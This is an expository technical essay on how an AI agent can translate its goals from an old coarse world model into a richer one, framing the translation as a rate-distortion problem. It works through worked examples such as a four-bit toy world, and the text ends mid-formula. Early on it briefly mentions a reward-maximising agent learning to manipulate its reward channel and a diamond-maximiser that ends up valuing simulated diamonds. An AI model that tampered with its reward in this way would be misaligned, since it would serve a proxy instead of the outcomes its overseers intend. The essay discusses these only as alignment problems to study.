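# Lossy maps from detailed to coarse world models, treated as a rate-distortion problem

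## Translating old concepts into a richer model, and the basics of rate-distortion theory

A world model, or ontology, is the set of states an agent can use to describe its surroundings, together with rules for how one state leads to the next and what the agent would observe in each. An agent with goals uses its model to predict the results of its actions and to score those results. If the goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees, the model needs to represent the room and its temperature. Sometimes an agent finds a more accurate model that doesn't contain the things its goal refers to.

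To carry the goal over, the agent needs a map from the states of the new model to the states of the old one, and almost every such map loses something. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, offers a way to choose among imperfect maps by weighing how much detail each one keeps against how much harm the missing detail does. The user of the theory must supply the measure of harm, and it is far from obvious where an agent that is still translating its own values should get one. Weighting errors by their effect on its values seems to require that the agent has already translated those values, while treating all predictions alike keeps a lot of information that no value depends on.

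The *coarse model* is the old model, and the agent's values refer to its possible states, called *coarse states*. The *fine model* is the new, more detailed model, and its possible states are called *fine states*.

### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of holding some region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, the motion of atoms determines temperature, so the agent's utility function, which assigns each state a number for how good it is, depends on how atoms move. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clear-cut objects and the model's basic vocabulary may not include them at all. The utility function is unchanged, but the new model does not supply the inputs it needs. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the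 agent cannot plan until it resolves the crisis.

People go through something similar. LessWrong, a discussion forum with a reference wiki, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Motives that made sense in the old picture of the world no longer make sense in the new one, and the person has to rebuild their preferences to fit it.

One option is to define the goal over the agent's own sensory input, which keeps the same form when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising the numbers it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world. The reward is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

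LessWrong's *ontology identification* describes a thought experiment in which nobody supplies a translation. An agent wants as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. Its designers knew only atomic physics, so every hypothesis it can consider is a universe of classical atoms. When evidence of nuclear and quantum physics arrives, none of these universes fits it directly. The simplest one that still fits contains an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the supposed universe outside the simulation, and gives no value to real diamonds, which are made of protons, neutrons and electrons.

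As a repair, de Blanc proposes a function φ from the new, fine model to the old, coarse one. If U gives a number to every coarse state, then applying φ first and U second gives a number to every fine state. The function maps new to old, even though the agent is moving from old to new, because the agent needs to score fine states and has scores only for coarse ones. The function φ is the *bridge*, and the combined function is the *translated utility*.

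The bridge may be probabilistic. Write b(y|x) for the probability with which the bridge assigns coarse state y to fine state x. The translated utility of x is then an average of old utilities:

U′(x) = Σ b(y|x) U(y), summed over the coarse states y.

An agent that knows the fine state exactly may still split it between two coarse states because that state resembles both, so the probabilities here need not express ignorance. For finite models, a bridge is a table with one column for each fine state and one row for each coarse state, where each column adds up to 1. The search procedure in the 2011 paper picks one of the many possible tables by making each model simulate the other as closely as it can, but the definition of translated utility does not require that procedure.

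### Merging and broken laws

A bridge can go wrong in two ways. It can send many fine states to one coarse state and so erase the differences between them, which we call *merging*. It can also produce coarse states that don't behave as the old model predicts, which we call *broken laws*.

If the fine model has more states than the coarse one, a bridge that is an ordinary function must send at least two fine states to the same coarse state. If the bridge is probabilistic, there are still too few coarse states to keep the possible outputs of every fine state separate, so the fine state cannot always be recovered from the coarse one.

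Merging detailed states into one coarse state is often harmless. Many molecular arrangements share one temperature, and a thermostat works without distinguishing them. Merging matters when the states that share a coarse state might deserve different scores. The diamond agent's old model had one kind of carbon. The nuclear model also has carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A bridge between the models has to either count a crystal of carbon-14 as diamond or not, and no fact in the old model helps decide which. As noted on LessWrong, redefining the old term therefore settles a question of value, even if nobody intended it to. The broader problem of identifying what the old values refer to in a new model is called the pointers problem.

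Translation can break the coarse model's laws, which are its rules for how states change over time. Ideally, converting a fine state to a coarse one and then applying the old rules would give the same result as letting the fine state evolve and then converting it. A toy case in de Blanc shows that this can be impossible. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells, where it can step left or right and a step into an end wall leaves it in place. It then learns that the corridor has five cells.

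Suppose some bridge made the old laws true. Stepping right at the right-hand end changes nothing, so the fifth fine cell must map to the only coarse cell with that property, the right end. After three steps left from there, the agent is in the second fine cell, and its coarse counterpart is already at the left end of the shorter corridor. A fourth step takes the agent to the first fine cell, while the counterpart stays put. The first and second fine cells must therefore both map to the coarse left end. A step right from the first fine cell leads to the second, so the counterpart should remain at the left end, but the old laws move it away, which is a contradiction. Randomising the bridge does not help, because each of these mappings is forced.

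Mathematicians have studied the corridor's question more generally for Markov chains, processes whose next state depends, apart from chance, only on the present one. They ask when a chain whose states are sorted into groups will still be a Markov chain if we observe only the groups, whatever the starting point. *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* (Geiger, Petrov and colleagues, 2013) states the exact condition as a matrix equation, which requires any two states in the same group to have the same total probability of jumping into each group. A chain that meets this condition for a given grouping is called *lumpable* with respect to that grouping.

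*Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (Geiger and Wu, 2016) describes lumpability as rare. In general the grouped process is not Markov of any order, so no fixed number of its most recent steps contains all the information relevant to the next one. For some chains, the only lawful groupings are the two trivial ones, which put each state in its own group or all states in one. An agent in an ontological crisis must meet a stricter condition, since the grouped process must obey the old model's particular law and not just some law.

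Those trivial groupings also show that reducing one kind of loss can increase the other. If everything is in one group, no law can fail, because the state never changes. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) gives an example in which one laboratory models smoking and lung cancer and another models smoking and a general health index. Translating the first model into the second gives an inconsistency of about 0.385, on a measure where 0 means that the two models agree about the effects of every intervention considered. Translating the first into a model with a single state gives 0, but that model carries no information. Splitting the groups further does not steadily repair the laws either, since Geiger and Wu's measure of lawlessness can rise as well as fall.

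Some old concepts can be recovered from any adequate new model, and temperature is the standard example. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when this must happen. They suppose that both models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and that each model contains a hidden variable that fully explains the correlation between those parts. The old variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the new one if and only if each part alone is enough to determine the old variable. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets these conditions, at least approximately, because distant chunks of the gas are independent given the temperature, and any sizeable chunk is enough to determine it. A new model that accounts for the correlation between chunks must therefore contain the temperature in some form, even if it doesn't include atoms.

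So the goal of de Blanc's thermostat may be easy to translate, with two caveats. First, such variables do not always exist. In the exact case, the two parts must share a quantity that each of them determines with certainty, and they must be independent given its value. Second, agents change models because the new one predicts *better*, so the agreement in predictions that Wentworth and Lorell assume holds only where the old model was already right. A gas with a hot end and a cold end has no single temperature for the goal to refer to.

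### Rate-distortion theory from the beginning

If some loss is unavoidable, the agent needs a way to compare imperfect bridges. Shannon's theory of lossy compression, which he made precise in 1959, provides one. It gives the fewest bits needed to describe a signal with no more than a given amount of error. For a bridge, the fine state is the signal and the coarse state is what the receiver gets.

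The theory takes two inputs: a *source distribution* p(x), which gives the probability of each fine state x, and a *distortion measure* d(x,y), a nonnegative number for how badly coarse state y represents fine state x. It does not specify how the agent obtains them. Given a bridge b(y|x), the average distortion is the sum of p(x) b(y|x) d(x,y) over all pairs of states.

It also needs a measure of how much detail gets through, and this takes a short detour through *entropy*. The entropy of a random quantity X is

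H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and it measures, in bits, how uncertain X is on average. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and four fair coins together have 4. A coin that lands heads 89 times in 100 has only about half a bit, since most of the time one can guess the result. Now let Y be the coarse state that the bridge assigns to X. Someone who learns Y still has some uncertainty about X, written H(X|Y). The drop in uncertainty is the *mutual information*:

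I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The mutual information, called the *rate* of the bridge, also equals the average of log₂( b(y|x) / q(y) ), where q(y) is the overall frequency of coarse state y. It is zero if the coarse state is independent of the fine state, and H(X) if the coarse state completely determines the fine state.

The rate-distortion function R(D) is then the smallest rate that any bridge can have while keeping its average distortion at or below D. Engineers want the smallest rate because they have to send every bit that the reconstruction contains, as Krishnamachari (2026) explains in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*. For a bridge, the idea is that any rate beyond R(D) passes on differences that the agent did not need, by the chosen distortion measure. R(D) never rises as D grows. It is also convex, so each further unit of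 tolerated distortion saves no more rate than the one before.

R(D) also has an operational meaning as a message length per state, but only for codes that handle long runs of states together. Krishnamachari gives the example of a code that compresses two fair coin flips into one bit. It keeps the first flip, and the receiver guesses that the second was the same. This code uses half a bit per flip and has an error rate of 25%, and no other one-bit code for two flips has a lower error rate. Yet R(0.25) is only about 0.19 bit per flip, which codes for very long sequences approach. A random bridge has exactly this mutual information while handling one state at a time, but in that case the quantity is not the length of any message.

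In practice one rarely fixes D in advance. One minimises a weighted sum instead:

rate + β × average distortion.

The *trade-off parameter* β is the price of distortion in bits. At β = 0 only size counts and the best bridge sends everything to the same place. As β grows, the best bridge becomes more and more detailed. Each value of β picks out a point on the R(D) curve, the point where the slope of the curve is −β, as Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, set out. (A recent overview of the field, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems*, has β as the negative reciprocal of the slope. That is right if one plots distortion against rate, and wrong for R(D) itself.)

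The best bridge for a given β has a simple form:

b(y|x) = q(y) × 2^(−β d(x,y)) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for x add up to 1. The derivation takes a few lines. Nudge one entry b(y|x) of the table up or down. The rate changes in proportion to p(x) log₂( b(y|x) / q(y) ), and the distortion term in proportion to p(x) β d(x,y). At the optimum no nudge that keeps the column total at 1 can lower the sum, so log₂( b(y|x) / q(y) ) + β d(x,y) must come to the same constant for every y the bridge uses. Solving for b(y|x) gives the formula. (Tishby and colleagues write it with the natural exponential, which multiplies β by 0.693 and changes nothing else.)

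Each coarse state's weight starts from how common that state is overall and falls exponentially with how badly it fits x. With β = 3, one extra unit of distortion divides the weight by 2³ = 8. Common coarse states start with more weight than rare ones, but this advantage matters less when β is larger.

### Computing the best bridge

The formula is circular. It gives the bridge in terms of the frequencies q(y), and these depend on the bridge. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently found in 1972 that one can simply go round the circle until the numbers settle:

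1. Guess the frequencies q(y). Equal shares will do. Each coarse state needs a share above zero, because the next step only multiplies, and a zero would stay zero for good.
2. For every fine state x, multiply each q(y) by 2^(−β d(x,y)), then divide by the total over all y. The result is a new bridge b(y|x).
3. Work out how often each coarse state now comes up: q(y) = Σ p(x) b(y|x), summed over the fine states.
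4. Return to step 2 with the new frequencies, and stop when rate and distortion no longer change.

No pass raises the weighted sum, and the procedure converges to its global minimum. In Krishnamachari's runs on a biased coin, 20 to 50 passes usually reached the limit of machine precision. Each run gives one point on the rate-distortion curve, and repeating the procedure for many values of β traces out the whole curve.

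This is hopeless in practice for anything like a physical world model. Exact formulas for R(D) exist only in a few special cases, and Wu and colleagues note that the size of the table grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Current work therefore approximates the answer with neural networks. De Blanc's own method does not scale to large models either. The theory mainly gives an agent in an ontological crisis a clear statement of the problem, plus small cases that can be solved completely.

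A bridge from a detailed world model to an older, coarser one must use the old model's states, with the old utilities already attached. Ordinary compression allows more freedom. The designer of an image format can choose the set of possible reconstructions to suit the images. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020), where a learning agent compresses its own state space, the algorithm can likewise use whatever abstract states are useful. The Blahut-Arimoto procedure suits bridge-building because, as Tishby and colleagues stress, it takes the set of representatives as given and optimises only the assignment. Choosing the representatives as well is harder, and in general the problem has no unique solution.

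Because the set of coarse states is fixed, however, average distortion cannot fall below the sum over fine states x of p(x) times the smallest d(x,y) available for x, no matter how high the rate. This floor is high when even the best-fitting coarse states fit badly. An engineer could lower it by adding an entry to the codebook. The agent could do so only by inventing a new coarse state and deciding what it is worth, but it wanted the translation to supply that value.

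Fixed targets also mean that labels matter, but relabelling does not change mutual information. A bridge that always swaps "diamond" and "not diamond" has the same rate as the correct one, so only the distortion measure distinguishes them.

### A four-bit world

Suppose each fine state in a toy world consists of four independent fair bits, so that there are sixteen equally likely fine states with an entropy of 4 bits. Three of the bits are *pattern bits*, which don't affect the old utility. The fourth is the *value bit*, and the old utility is equal to it. The simplest coarse model that can express this has two states, good and bad. Let the distortion be 1 when the bridge sends a fine state to the wrong coarse state and 0 otherwise, so that the average distortion is the probability of error.

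What does a given error probability D cost in bits? The distortion depends only on the value bit, so by the exponential formula the best bridge does too. It ignores the pattern bits, and the problem shrinks to a single fair bit V and its coarse version Y. The rate is H(V) − H(V|Y), and H(V) is 1 bit, so a low rate means leaving as much uncertainty about V as the error budget allows. Someone who knows Y can work out V exactly on learning whether the bridge made an error. The remaining uncertainty about V is therefore the uncertainty about whether an error occurred. With an error probability of at most D, for D up to one half, this cannot exceed

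h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1−D) log₂ (1−D),

the *binary entropy* of D. A bridge that flips the value bit at random with probability D, regardless of its value, reaches this bound. Hence

R(D) = 1 − h(D), for D between 0 and ½.

| Error probability D | Rate R(D), in bits | β at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 6.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 4.2 |
| 0.11 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
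| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Perfect accuracy requires the full bit, and allowing errors in 11% of cases halves the information needed. The first percentage point of error alone reduces it by 0.08 bit. Going from 25% to 50% error, where the coarse state is useless, reduces it by only 0.19 bit.

The Blahut-Arimoto procedure gives the same answer. With β = 3, an error divides a coarse state's weight by eight. We start from a deliberately bad guess, in which 80% of fine states come out as good. For a good fine state, the weights are 0.8 for good and 0.2/8 = 0.025 for bad, so the bridge maps it to good with probability 0.97. For a bad fine state, they are 0.2 for bad and 0.8/8 = 0.1 for good, so the bridge maps it to bad with probability 0.67 and to good with probability 0.33. The share of states that come out as good is now the average of 0.97 and 0.33, or 0.65. Further rounds give 0.56, 0.53 and 0.51,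 approaching 0.5. The error probability falls from 18% to 13% and settles at one in nine, where the rate is 0.497 bit.

Making the bridge random lowers the rate substantially. Suppose instead that the bridge is an ordinary function that sends two of the sixteen fine states to the wrong side, an error probability of 12.5%. Its rate is 0.95 bit if both errors go in the same direction and 1 bit if they go in opposite directions, so allowing the errors barely lowers the rate, if at all. The random bridge with the same error probability needs only 0.46 bit.

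The two bridges also affect the translated utility very differently. Under the function, a misplaced bad state scores a full 1, so an agent that maximises translated utility will steer towards it. Under the random bridge with 12.5% error, every good fine state scores 0.875 on average and every bad one 0.125. The gap is narrower, but the ranking is still perfect, and even gambles between the states keep their order because all good states share one score and all bad states share the other. An agent that works out this average for each fine state would choose exactly as if the bridge made no errors. The errors do harm only if the agent can't see the fine state and has to act on the single coarse state that the bridge outputs, in which case the loss can be serious.

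## What the size of a map means

Rate is only one measure of a map's size, and which bridge is smallest depends on the measure. The random bridge with 12.5% error has roughly half the rate of an ordinary function with the same error, but it uses the same two coarse states, takes slightly more words to describe, and needs a supply of random numbers to run.

### Coarse states, entropy and rate

The simplest measure is the number of coarse states that the bridge uses. An agent that stores every result as a label of fixed length needs log₂ of that number in bits, which is 1 bit for two coarse states and 4 bits for sixteen. If some coarse states are much more common than others, the agent can save space by packing many labels together and giving the common combinations shorter codes. The average length per label then approaches the entropy H(Y) of the coarse state. The rate can be lower still,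 because it leaves out any randomness that the bridge itself adds:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The rate never exceeds the entropy, and the entropy never exceeds log₂ of the number of coarse states. All three are equal for a function that uses its coarse states equally often. They differ for a bridge that ignores the fine state and chooses between two coarse states by a fair coin toss. Its rate is zero, the same as for a bridge that sends everything to "good", but each result takes 1 bit to store. Researchers sometimes use one measure in place of another. For example, *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) uses the rate as a proxy for the number of dimensions of a coarse variable, and notes that the entropy would work similarly.

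In *The deterministic information bottleneck*, Strouse and Schwab (2016) argue for replacing the rate with the entropy H(Y). They start from the information bottleneck, a version of rate-distortion theory in which distortion is the information lost about some further variable. They argue that the rate limits communication, while people who compress things often care about the resources needed to represent the result, such as the number of neurons that a memory occupies. They compared the two methods on randomly generated problems with 256 inputs. When compression was given the most weight, the ordinary information bottleneck produced compressed states with more entropy than the originals, because the rate does not penalise spreading every input evenly over many labels.

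With entropy as the size term, at least one best bridge is an ordinary function. Entropy is a concave function of the frequencies q(y), and both these frequencies and the average distortion are linear in the entries of the bridge's table. The sum H(Y) + β × average distortion is therefore concave in those entries, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of the set of allowed tables, where every column has a single 1. Strouse and Schwab reach the same conclusion by a limiting argument, which also gives a rule that sends x to the coarse state y with the largest value of log₂ q(y) − β d(x,y). This rule favors a common coarse state over a rare one unless the rare one fits x sufficiently better.

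In the four-bit world, reading the value bit correctly has 1 bit of entropy and no distortion, for a total of 1. Sending everything to "good" has no entropy and 50% error, for a total of β/2. This constant map is best below β = 2, and the exact map is best above it. At β = 3, using the rate gave a bridge with one error in nine, but using entropy gives one with no errors. The iterative procedure also becomes less reliable. If it starts at β = 3 with more than eight ninths of fine states mapped to "good", it sends everything to "good" in the first round and stays there, with a total of 1.5 instead of 1.

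The function that misplaces two bad states has the lowest entropy of any function with at most 12.5% error, but no value of β selects it. Tan, Tegmark and Chuang (2022), in *Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck*, show that this is typical. When they limited entropy instead of fixing β, they found many optimal functions that minimizing the weighted sum cannot find, and these made up almost all of the optimal trade-offs in their experiments. An agent restricted to ordinary functions should therefore limit the distortion or the entropy instead of relying on β. This makes the search harder, because the number of possible groupings grows faster than exponentially with the number of fine states.

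Marzen (2024) objects in *Comment on Deterministic Information Bottleneck* that no rate-distortion theorem supports the entropy version. The theoretical optimum is the R(D) curve. Codes can approach it by using longer blocks, meaning more symbols coded together, but minimising entropy does not show how close a code comes to it. Marzen accepts the method for clustering, but for lossy compression only if the objective also includes block length.

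This objection is weak for a bridge that handles one state at a time. Marzen also points out that the random assignments behind the R(D) curve make terrible codes, because the number of bits needed to code their outputs is given by the entropy, not the rate. An agent that records single coarse states therefore has good reason to measure the map's size by entropy.

### Writing the map down

None of these measures depends on how hard the bridge is to state. Suppose we toss a coin for each of the sixteen fine states to decide whether it counts as good. There are 2¹⁶ possible results, so writing one down takes 16 bits, or 15 if we record only which states belong together and not which group is good. The rate of such a split is at most 1 bit. The identity map, which copies the fine state into a coarse model with sixteen states, has a rate of 4 bits, but its rule, "copy the input", is about as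 short as a rule can be.

| Bridge | Coarse states used | Rate (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Bits to write down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything to "good" | 1 | 0 | 0 | very few |
| Fair coin toss | 2 | 0 | 1 | very few |
| Value bit | 2 | 1 | 1 | about 2, to name the bit |
| Value bit with one error in nine | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | about 2, plus the error rate |
| Arbitrary two-way split | at most 2 | at most 1 | at most 1 | 15 or 16 |
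| Identity | 16 | 4 | 4 | very few |

(The last column leaves out the few bits needed to say what kind of rule follows.)

The gap between the number of bits needed to write down a map and the map's rate grows quickly with the size of the fine state. If the fine state had 40 bits, an arbitrary two-way split would take 2⁴⁰ bits to write down, about 137 gigabytes, but its rate would still be at most 1 bit. Shannon's theory doesn't count the bits needed to write down the map because the sender and receiver agree on their code in advance and can reuse it indefinitely.

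The usual way to make "bits to write down" precise is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object and then halts. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) explains that if a string has no exploitable pattern, a program that generates it essentially has to contain it. Most strings are like this. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the counting argument that there are too few short programs for all strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, but for a table with sixteen entries that constant can be larger than all the differences between bridges.

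Description length alone would favour trivial maps, so it needs a counterweight. A *two-part code* counts the bits for a rule and then the bits for whatever the rule leaves unexplained. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) gives a compact formula, following Finzi and colleagues. For data D, one looks for the program P that minimises

length of P + expected value of −log₂ (probability that P gives to D),

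among programs that finish within some time limit.

To use this for a bridge, we have to decide what the data are. If they are the fine states themselves, no bridge in the four-bit world saves any bits to offset its own length. Naming the coarse state takes 1 bit and naming the fine state within its group of eight takes 3 more, which is the same 4 bits needed without a bridge. It makes more sense to use the right verdicts as the data, meaning the coarse state that the distortion measure counts as correct for each fine state.

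Suppose the right verdict matches the value bit in all but two of the sixteen cases. Naming the value bit takes 2 bits, stating the number of exceptions takes 4.1, and identifying them takes 6.9. The total is 13 bits, compared with 16 for the full table. With four or more exceptions, the full table would be shorter.

A distortion limit changes what the agent has to write down. If it tolerates errors in 12.5% of cases, it can leave out both exceptions and keep only the 2-bit rule. It now looks for the shortest rule whose errors stay within the limit, instead of minimising the combined length of the rule and its exceptions. *Compression of Voxelized Vector Field Data by Boxes is Hard* (2025) studies a problem of this kind, in which the list of assignments has to be compressed. If the decoder may be any program, and some item has infinitely many acceptable replacements, no algorithm can solve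 the problem in general. A map to finitely many coarse states doesn't meet the second condition, although finding the shortest program for its table can still be infeasible.

### Compressing a single object

Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, build a rate-distortion theory on description length. For one object x they define

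r_x(δ) = the smallest C(y) among all y with d(x,y) ≤ δ,

where C(y) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the representation y. The definition needs no source distribution, because it concerns a single object and not an average over many. For a bridge, x can be the whole table of right verdicts, and y a simpler table that differs from it in at most a fraction δ of the entries.

In the four-bit world, ignoring constants, the table for the value bit takes 2 bits at every δ below one half, since every simpler table is wrong half the time. The table with two exceptions drops from 13 bits to 2 as soon as δ reaches one eighth. For arbitrary tables the saving is smaller. Only 137 tables differ from any given table in at most two entries, counting the table itself, so a fixed-length code that approximates all 65,536 tables this closely needs at least 9 bits.

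These curves look nothing like the smooth R(D) curve of the same world. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the curves of individual objects can take almost any decreasing shape, within limits on how steep they can be. In one of their examples, raising the permitted share of wrong bits from one sixth to one third barely reduces the size of the map. Averaging the individual curves over a well-behaved source gives something close to Shannon's curve, but an agent building one particular bridge can't rely on that average.

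They also show that if some y shares little information with x, another y with the same distortion has a complexity about as low as that shared information. So for a single object, unlike in Shannon's theory, if a low rate is possible at a given distortion, a short description is too.

The theory can also guide how much detail to keep. Another two-part code for x gives a set that contains x, then x's position in that set. If this description is about as short as the best description of x, the set captures all the regularity in x and the position is noise. The simplest such set, the *minimal sufficient statistic*, is a natural choice for how much detail to keep. But "noise" here means only that no short rule predicts it. In a large table of verdicts with a few scattered exceptions, the exceptions would count as noise even if the agent cared about them greatly.

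Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. We can run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest one that has worked so far, but in general we can't tell when to stop. Some researchers use computable measures instead. *Universal Random Coding for Successive Refinement of Individual Sequences* (2026), for example, uses Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is based on a standard compression algorithm.

de Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, put the theory into practice by using the length of a compressed file in place of Kolmogorov complexity. They wrote a compressor similar to the common program bzip2, and a genetic algorithm that bred candidate representations by mutating and recombining them. They ran it on a small greyscale picture of a mouse, the same picture with noise, a black-and-white cross with 377 of its 4,096 pixels flipped, and a passage from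 Oscar Wilde with 68 random typing errors.

The method worked best on the cross. The noisy image compressed to 3,179 bits. The representation with the shortest total code took 260 bits and differed from the clean cross in 3 pixels, whereas a simple filter that looked at neighbouring pixels left 40 wrong. The method reduced the errors in the Wilde passage from 68 to 46, though some of its "corrections" were wrong but plausible, such as "yearned" for a garbled "learned". On the clean mouse, it did slightly better than the image format JPEG2000 at the same size, but it took days or weeks, while JPEG2000 took seconds.

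The choice of compressor affected the results. The compressor used 2,736 bits to encode the noise in the cross, while a code that numbers all patterns of exactly 377 flipped pixels and gives the number of the right one would need only about 1,810. At low rates the mouse turned into rectangles, which de Rooij and Vitányi attribute to the compressor handling rectangles better than round shapes. An agent that used an off-the-shelf compressor to choose a simple bridge would inherit similar biases, which are unrelated to its values.

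De Rooij and Vitányi also tried compressing the Wilde passage after giving the compressor the rest of the novel's first two chapters, on the assumption that sender and receiver both had them. This reduced the compressed size of the clean passage from 3,344 bits to 1,746. An agent building a map to translate between its detailed and coarse models already has both models, so the fair measure of the map's size is its length *given* those models.

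### Paying to run the coarse model

A short description is of little use if nobody can find it or has the computing power to run it. Finzi and colleagues discuss pseudorandom generators, short programs whose output looks like coin tosses to any efficient test. A bridge that split the fine states with such a generator would have a tiny description length, but an agent without the generator's secret seed would have to store the whole table. Limits on computing can also make longer models worthwhile. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells follows a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rules, while a limited one can predict better by learning the kinds of moving object that form on the grid.

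Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, treat computation as the main cost. Their framework, State Space Compression, has three maps:

- π turns the initial fine state into a coarse state.
- φ moves the coarse state forward in time.
- ρ turns the coarse state into a prediction of some quantity of interest.

The scientist has to supply the process that governs the fine states, including the probability of each starting state, and the quantity to predict. They also have to supply an accuracy function, which scores a prediction against the true value, and a set of weights for how much each future moment matters. The coarse states and the three maps are then open to choice, and the best choice minimises

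κ × computation cost + α × inaccuracy,

where κ and α are the weights on the two costs.

The computation cost covers π once and φ and ρ throughout the run. Wolpert and colleagues include it because, in their view, a coarse model is meant to save people from simulating the fine one. The identity map would be best if only accuracy counted, and a coarse state that never changes would be enough if only lawful behaviour counted. Once π has set the starting point, the coarse model runs without further information from the fine one, so repeated corrections cannot mask the errors of a bad φ.

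Libby, Grochow and colleagues (2016), in *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen*, applied the framework to a simulation of fungi and algae that live alone or join up as lichens. They compressed twelve variables to between one and five to predict how common certain genotypes would be. With n coarse variables and t time steps, running the maps takes 6tn² + n(23 − 3t) + 2t arithmetic operations. For 100 steps, that is 523 operations with one variable and 13,815 with five. As they gave computation more weight, the best number of variables fell from five to one. Four was never the best number, because the fourth variable improved accuracy too little to justify the extra computation. They also considered the effort of measuring free-living fungi and algae, which are microscopic. When accuracy had a low enough weight, leaving those organisms out was better even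 if measuring them took no effort, because the extra data made the maps take more computation.

For an agent in an ontological crisis, the old model already fixes the coarse states and φ, and the old utility function takes the place of ρ. How often the agent has to apply π and φ depends on which model it plans in. If it translates its present situation into the old model and plans there, it applies π once and φ at every step. If it plans in the new model and scores outcomes by translated utility, it never applies φ, but it has to apply π to every outcome it considers.

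### Choosing a measure for a bridge

Description length is the relevant measure of size for a bridge that the agent has to store. A record of the coarse states that the bridge has produced takes up separate storage. Its size per entry is the entropy of the coarse states, or log₂ of the number of coarse states if the labels have fixed length. In the world with 40-bit fine states, such a record would need about a trillion entries to take up as much space as an arbitrary table.

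For a bridge that the agent has to run, the size that matters is the number of operations per use times the number of uses. Description length is a poor guide to this total. "Simulate the crystal for a year and see whether it is still a crystal" is a short rule, but no planner could apply it to millions of outcomes.

The rate is most suitable as a measure of a map's size when coarse states have to be sent in long blocks through a limited channel. A bridge that only scores outcomes has no such channel. Its rate still measures how much detail about the fine state reaches the coarse one, which is useful to know, but the agent doesn't have to transmit that information. The rate also has a large practical advantage, because the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the best bridge for any β, while no algorithm can compute the shortest description in general.

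To defend a bridge as the *simple* reading of the old values, the agent or its designers need its description length given both models. Even then, the simplest bridge may be wrong. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant worries that a strong simplicity requirement could exclude the correct translation, because translating from a very large and sophisticated AI predictor may take a complicated program. The reply is that the method only has to work when the predictor already computes something close to what the translation needs. The bridge is then little more than a pointer to the right part of the fine model, so it is reasonable to expect it to be short. If the fine model contains nothing close to the old concept, the correct bridge may be long, and a preference for short ones would favour a wrong translation.

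## Measuring loss by prediction

Both of the agent's models predict what it will observe, so one way to measure the loss from a bridge is by how much worse the predictions become when a coarse state replaces a fine one. This measure is called *predictive distortion*, and an agent can compute it before it knows the value of anything in the new model.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc's 2011 procedure measures loss this way. It applies to *finite-state models*, which have a finite set of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading whose probabilities depend on the new state. For each action a, a table Tᵃ lists the transition probabilities. Another table, A, lists the probability of each sensor reading in each state. In every table, each column stands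 for a state and sums to 1. The old and new models have different states but the same actions and sensor readings, because those belong to the agent's body.

De Blanc wants the bridge φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from those names, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly identical, φ should come close to such a matching. De Blanc expects the models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality.

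A second map, ψ, goes from coarse states to fine ones. (De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) With both maps, each model can simulate the other. For example, to predict the effect of an action on a fine state, we translate the state into a coarse one with φ, apply the coarse model's transition table, and translate the result back with ψ. If the maps are good, the result is close to the fine model's prediction.

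The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how close. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log₂( p(i)/q(i) ),

which is the average number of extra bits per outcome that we pay for using a code designed for q when the outcomes follow p. It is zero only if the two distributions agree, and infinite if q rules out something that can happen under p. It is also asymmetric. If a coin is fair and we expect heads three times in four, the divergence is 0.21 bit. If the coin lands heads three times in four and we think it is fair, the divergence is 0.19 bit.

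De Blanc chooses φ and ψ together to minimise

Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

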